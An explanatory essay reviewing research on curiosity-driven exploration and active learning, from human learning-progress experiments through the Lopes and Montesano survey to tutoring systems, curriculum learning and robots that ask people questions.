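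The experiment that inspired LPM measured performance directly. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) had 382 people guess which of two foods cartoon monsters from four families liked. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the answer. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and the third required people to combine two features. In the fourth, the answers were random, so nobody could learn them. After 15 compulsory trials with each family, people could divide 250 more trials among the families as they wished. Ten and colleagues told 196 of them to learn as much as possible for a test at the end and gave the other 186 no goal.

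Statistical models of these choices fitted best when they included both learning progress and a tendency to avoid tasks that people already did well. But people preparing for the test spent 37 percent of their trials on the random family, well above the 25 percent expected by chance. An agent that followed only learning progress should have left that family early, whereas one that sought errors would have stayed. People without a goal spent 23 percent of their trials there and 33 percent on the easiest family. Learning progress therefore seems to be one influence among several, and a strong wish to master everything may outweigh it. People who knew a test was coming could also have had good reason to keep checking whether the random family had a hidden rule.

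Poli and colleagues found a similar mixture in 55 people, most of them about 20 years old. Three characters took turns hiding behind a hedge, and the players guessed where each would reappear. One character's positions were very noisy, another often changed its usual hiding place, and the third was intermediate in both respects. Players could switch characters whenever they liked and received no reward for a correct guess. Poli and colleagues used a model of learning to estimate each player's progress from trial to trial, so they didn't have to rely on players' own reports.

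Players were more likely to stay with a character while they were improving. An increase of one standard deviation in progress lowered the odds of leaving by about 12 percent. When they did leave, the same increase in *expected* progress raised the odds of choosing a character by 27 percent, while novelty raised them by 139 percent, although its influence faded during the game. Poli and colleagues call the first result direct evidence that people explore to maximize learning progress, which is too strong a claim for an effect of this size. Their measure of current progress is also the second-to-last error minus the last error, so a single bad guess lowers it. Players who gave up on a character after a bad guess would produce much the same pattern, and the analysis doesn't control for the size of the last error.

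People may also judge how much they could learn before making any progress. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) cites work by Liquin and Lombrozo in which people's curiosity depended partly on whether they thought exploring further would teach them something. Unlike a robot that keeps separate statistics for each state-action pair, someone who has just learned to use a screwdriver can guess that it is now worth trying again to fix a broken cupboard.

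## Exploring alone, choosing tasks and asking people: the 2014 survey

In *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, Lopes and Montesano (2014) treat exploring alone, choosing one's own tasks and asking people questions as versions of one problem, in which an agent decides what data to gather next. A person who can't repair a cupboard, for example, can keep trying, practise on something easier first, or ask a neighbour. Lopes and Montesano use the term active learning for any situation in which an agent looks for data instead of waiting to receive it, which excludes a robot that learns only from random movements or previously recorded demonstrations.

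Lopes and Montesano believed that nobody had brought these methods together before. The version they posted in March 2014 is labeled "Draft v0.7", and one footnote still contains an author's complaint about a sentence.

### Choosing a point, a task or a route

Their main example is a robot that maps some quantity over a region, such as air pollution. The survey's first equation defines the robot's best exploration policy, in slightly shortened form, as

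π* = arg max f(π, C(π), L(ĝ))

The policy π is a plan for moving and measuring, in which later steps may depend on earlier readings. C(π) is the cost of the plan, for example in battery power and time. ĝ is the map the robot would build from the data, and the loss L is the error of that map compared with the true pollution levels g. The function f combines the cost and the loss into one score, so the best policy is the one that best balances accuracy against cost. In general, nobody can compute this policy, and Lopes and Montesano deliberately leave f vague. The equation is useful mainly for comparing methods, which differ in the policies they allow and in the costs and losses they assume.

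A robot that doesn't know the true levels can't compute the loss, which is the error of its map, so it needs a substitute. It can measure where its predictions are least certain, or fit several models and measure where they disagree most. It can also track learning progress, for which the survey gives only the approximate formula for ζ̂, which rises when a cupboard blocks a door. Lopes and Montesano recommend measures of this kind when some parts of the world are harder to learn than others and the agent doesn't know which. Their example is a robot that maps most places well but fails in front of mirrors.

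They then sort the methods by what the agent chooses and what it wants to know:

| The agent chooses | To find the best value | To learn the whole function |
|---|---|---|
| A point | Bayesian optimization | Classical active learning |
| A task from a list | Multi-armed bandits | Active learning for bandits |
| A trajectory | Exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning | Pure exploration |

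If the mapping robot chooses points, it picks the most useful place for its next reading and ignores the journey there. If it chooses tasks, it might decide whether to map the beach or the forest first. Choosing a trajectory is hardest, because the effort each move takes depends on where the last one ended, and the robot also learns something on the way. R-MAX and ζ-R-MAX fall into this last category.

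The columns matter because a robot that only has to find the most polluted spot can do well with a poor map. If its map puts the peak at the harbour, where the true level is 85, but the true peak is 90, beside a factory, the loss is 5 however wrong the rest of the map is. It also matters when the loss is counted. The 2012 grid experiments scored only the model the agent had learned, whereas a PAC-MDP guarantee concerns the mistakes it makes while learning.

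### When a greedy choice is good enough

Even choosing points is hard to do perfectly, because the value of one reading depends on the others. Many practical methods are greedy, meaning that they take whichever reading helps most right now. This works well when readings have diminishing returns, so that each one adds at least as much early on as it would later. Mathematicians call such a function submodular:

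F(A ∪ {x}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {x}) − F(B), whenever B contains A

Here F(A) is the value of a set of readings A, and x is a new reading. The survey describes the property correctly but prints this inequality backwards.

Suppose the robot can take two photographs of a region of 12 squares. It can see the six western squares from a western tower, the six eastern squares from an eastern tower, and four squares on each side from a hill in the middle. A greedy robot starts on the hill because it can see eight squares from there. Either tower then adds only two more, for a total of ten, while the two towers together would have covered all 12. Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that a greedy choice of this kind always achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the best possible value, provided that extra readings never reduce F. The shortfall can therefore reach 37 percent, which the survey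 mistakenly gives as 33 percent.

Lopes and Oudeyer (2012) applied similar reasoning to study time in *The Strategic Student Approach for Life-Long Exploration and Learning*. Their student has limited time and wants the highest average score over several topics. Suppose the student has five hours for two topics, each worth 100 points. In the first topic, every hour halves the gap to full marks, so the first three hours earn 50, 25 and 12.5 points. In the second, every hour closes a fifth of the gap, so the first three hours earn 20, 16 and 12.8 points. A greedy student spends two hours on the first topic and three on the second, for 123.8 points, the highest possible total.

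Suppose a third topic earns nothing in its first two hours and 90 points in its third, because the student has to master the basics first. The greedy student never studies it, although three hours on this topic and two on the first would have earned 165 points. The guarantee no longer applies because the returns increase before they diminish. Lopes and Montesano warn that in some problems a greedy method can do worse than exploring at random.

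A real student doesn't know the learning curves in advance either, and can only find out how quickly a topic brings progress by studying it. The choice is therefore a multi-armed bandit problem in which the reward is progress, which changes as the student learns. Lopes and Oudeyer used variants of EXP4, a bandit algorithm that doesn't assume fixed rewards. It combines several "experts", each of which tracks the recent quality of every option, and over time it does about as well as the best of them. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) reports that the 2012 analysis showed that picking the topic with the most progress is nearly optimal for important classes of learner. Those classes probably don't include a learner facing the slow third topic. After an hour without progress, the algorithm would return to that topic only in occasional random trials,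 which would have to add up to two more hours before the student made any progress.

The "topics" can also be different ways of learning one thing. Lopes and Oudeyer let their algorithm choose among R-MAX, ε-greedy and random exploration, but it could switch only at the start of an episode, after a reset. Hester, Lopes and Stone (2013) removed that restriction in *Learning Exploration Strategies*. As Lopes and Montesano describe it, their agent follows one strategy at a time and uses importance sampling to estimate how much reward the others would have earned. For example, if another strategy was twice as likely to choose the same action, the result counts double for that strategy. The agent did better than it did with any single strategy. Importance sampling can't help with actions that the current strategy never takes, so the agent still has to try the alternatives sometimes. Benureau and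 Oudeyer (2018), in *Diversity-Driven Selection of Exploration Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandits*, rewarded each strategy for the variety of effects it produced, so no outside reward was needed.

### Tasks that cannot be learned yet

All of this assumes that somebody has supplied the list of topics. The survey uses that assumption, among others, to separate traditional active learning from artificial curiosity. Both try to learn with little time and data, but they differ in other ways:

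| Active learning | Artificial curiosity |
|---|---|
| The tasks are fixed | The tasks change, and the agent selects them |
| Every part is learnable | Some parts may not be |
| The agent can learn everything in the limit | A lifetime is too short to learn everything |
| The aim is to reduce uncertainty | The aim is to improve progress |

The household robot that can't yet repair a cupboard is a hard case for both strategies. If the pieces fall differently at every attempt, a robot that seeks uncertainty will keep dropping them, while one that seeks progress will give up and may not try again once it can handle tools. The survey's contrast between what is learnable and what isn't doesn't account for what will become learnable later.

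One solution is to have an expert order the tasks. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Clement, Roy, Oudeyer and Lopes, 2015) describes software that taught children aged seven and eight to break numbers into parts by handling money. A teacher first sorted the exercises by type and level. An algorithm called ZPDES then offered each child mostly the exercises on which that child's errors were falling fastest. When a child stopped improving on an exercise, the software dropped it and unlocked harder ones.

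*Prerequisite Structure Discovery in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2024), which adapts ZPDES, shows how software can measure progress from single answers. The software keeps a running estimate of the child's success rate on each exercise and subtracts it from the latest result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If a child's success rate is steady at 40 percent, each success scores +0.6 and each failure −0.4. These scores average zero, and the average is positive only when the child is improving.

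Oudeyer and colleagues report a trial with 400 children in 11 schools that compared ZPDES with an expert teacher's sequence, which included branches for different kinds of error. With ZPDES, children of all levels reached harder exercises and improved more between a test before the training and one after it. The test result is better evidence, because the software controls when children get harder exercises. But the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from tracking progress, because it compared one complete system with one expert's sequence, and ZPDES also relied on a teacher's ordering. Oudeyer and colleagues also don't give the size of the difference. For scale, *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a meta-analysis of American studies, found that tutoring software in general raised standardized test scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared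 with ordinary classes.

Without an expert, an agent can keep trying tasks at random. In work that Inria's Flowers Lab summarizes on its blog, Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019) treated the training of simulated walking robots as a strategic student problem. Their teaching program, ALP-GMM, chose obstacle courses for a walker, picking a fifth of them at random. It compared the walker's score on each new course with the walker's score on the most similar earlier one, using the absolute difference to detect forgetting as well as improvement.

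Choosing tasks by progress helps mainly when many of the tasks teach the learner little, so the benefit depended on the walker. Short-legged walkers could not manage most of the courses. With ALP-GMM they mastered 14.9 percent of the test courses, significantly more than with random courses, but with a curriculum designed by hand they mastered more than 20 percent. With walkers of ordinary build, ALP-GMM beat the hand-made curriculum. Four-legged walkers learned nearly everything, and they did just as well with random courses. The hand-made curriculum was the worst option for them, apparently because it ended with only the hardest courses and the walkers forgot the easy ones.

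That is the case in the text-based world that Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) built in *MAGELLAN* for an agent based on a small language model. The agent receives goals in plain language, such as picking up an object or growing an animal. Plants need water, herbivores need plants and carnivores need herbivores, so a goal is impossible if something in the chain is missing. Of the 25,000 training goals, 80 percent were impossible and only 0.1 percent involved carnivores.

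MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success at any goal. Learning progress is the absolute difference between the model's current prediction and an earlier version's prediction. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, success at one goal also changes the predictions for others like it, including ones the agent has never tried. The agent uses a bandit scheme from Lopes and Oudeyer to pick goals in proportion to their estimated learning progress, but still picks at least a fifth of them at random.

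After 500,000 attempts, the MAGELLAN agent succeeded at least 90 percent of the time in every category. No other method did this without help from an expert, and an agent that kept a separate record for each goal never mastered the carnivore goals. An agent whose goals an expert had sorted into groups learned faster than MAGELLAN. When it explored, it picked a group at random, so it tried a carnivore goal about one time in five, compared with about one in a thousand for MAGELLAN's random choices.

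MAGELLAN can extend progress estimates from one goal to similar ones, but it still needs luck or an expert to find the first success of a new kind. In one test, Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals while the agent was making progress on carnivores, and MAGELLAN carried its estimates over to the new goals. In another, the agent had mastered the easy goals and was making no progress on any goal. MAGELLAN then had no advantage over separate records, and the agent with expert groups found the next learnable goals sooner. Gaven and colleagues also advise against generalizing from a small model in a controlled world to open-ended learning in the real world.

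### People as a source of data

If an expert's grouping helps that much, an agent might benefit from asking for it. Lopes and Montesano list many things a teacher can provide, including hints about where to explore, demonstrations, judgements of the agent's behaviour and the goal itself. The best kind of help depends on the task. For example, it is easier to show someone a dance than to score it, while a tennis coach needs to do both.

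Much of the theory of active learning assumes an oracle, a source that answers every question consistently and without bias. But people get tired of questions, and their answers can be ambiguous. In a study by Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), people training a software agent often rewarded it for trying something new, but the agent treated every reward as an evaluation of the action itself. Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer (2013) didn't even assume that the robot knew what the teacher's signals meant. Their robot had to work out the task and the meaning of the signals at the same time, by looking for a combination in which the two were consistent.

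Since asking has drawbacks, the agent must also decide when to ask. The simplest rule is to ask whenever it is unsure what to do. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2013), in *Strategic Robot Learner for Interactive Goal-Babbling*, instead used learning progress to decide. Their simulated arm learned to throw a ball and to place it at a chosen angle. It could practise alone, copy the movements of one of three teachers, or try to achieve a teacher's result in its own way. The first teacher was an expert in throwing and the other two in placing, but the third teacher's movements didn't suit the robot's body. The robot seldom copied those movements, but it aimed for the third teacher's results as often as for the second's. It made fewer errors than robots restricted to one way of learning, and it practised alone more as its skill grew. The teachers were stored sets of demonstrations, so the experiment provides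 little evidence about learning from tired or confusing teachers.

A robot may also ask people for information when exploring alone would be dangerous. R-MAX sends a robot toward the places it has learned least about, and in a real landscape one of these could be a bog. Lopes and Montesano point out that most exploration methods share this optimism about the unknown, although robots in the real world usually have to explore in small, safe steps. They describe a method by Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) in which the robot estimates before each step whether it will be able to return. A mapping robot using this method would avoid the bog and leave it blank on its map. It could then ask someone who knows the area to fill the gap. Doshi and colleagues (2008) had already designed an agent that asks when experimenting for itself would be too risky.

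Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) worked out which question to ask when the agent doesn't know its goal. Their method belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent watches someone act and infers the reward that person is pursuing. Usually many rewards fit the demonstrations. Suppose someone has steered the mapping robot from the beach to the forest, perhaps to follow the pollution, perhaps to keep its wheels dry. The robot draws four rewards at random, favouring those that fit the route best, and works out what each would have it do in three places:

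| Place | Best action under each of the four rewards |
|---|---|
| Jetty | north, north, north, north |
| Dune | north, north, north, east |
| Fork | north, north, east, east |

The robot asks about the fork, where the rewards disagree most. A question about the jetty would be wasted. If the four rewards were equally probable and the person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the answer "east" lowers the combined probability of the two rewards that favoured north from 50 percent to 10 percent. The robot compares actions instead of rewards because two different rewards can lead to the same behaviour everywhere, in which case it has no practical need to tell them apart. A weakness of the rule is that the robot might hardly ever visit the fork. Cohn and colleagues later extended the method to account for how much an answer would reduce the robot's overall uncertainty.

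The survey's first equation treats a person's answer and a pollution reading alike, as data. It also takes the loss as given, but a person's answer can change the loss. If the robot's owner says that only the beach matters, errors in the forest no longer count, even though the robot's map is no more accurate than before. Inverse reinforcement learning can fit such an answer into the equation by treating the person's reward as the unknown function g. That works if people have settled goals and their answers are noisy reports of them, but less well if they are still making up their minds or if the question influences the answer.

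Later readings can also expose the error if the robot misreads its pollution sensor, but no pollution reading will reveal that it has misunderstood what its owner wants, so it may produce an excellent map of the wrong thing. Lopes and Montesano come close to this point when they warn that extra rewards from a teacher must not change the task. Their survey also describes a cleaning robot, built by Mason and Lopes (2011), that memorizes the arrangement of a room whenever its user calls the room tidy. The robot has no other standard of tidiness, so if a tired user says "tidy" just to end the session, it will learn that arrangement as its goal.
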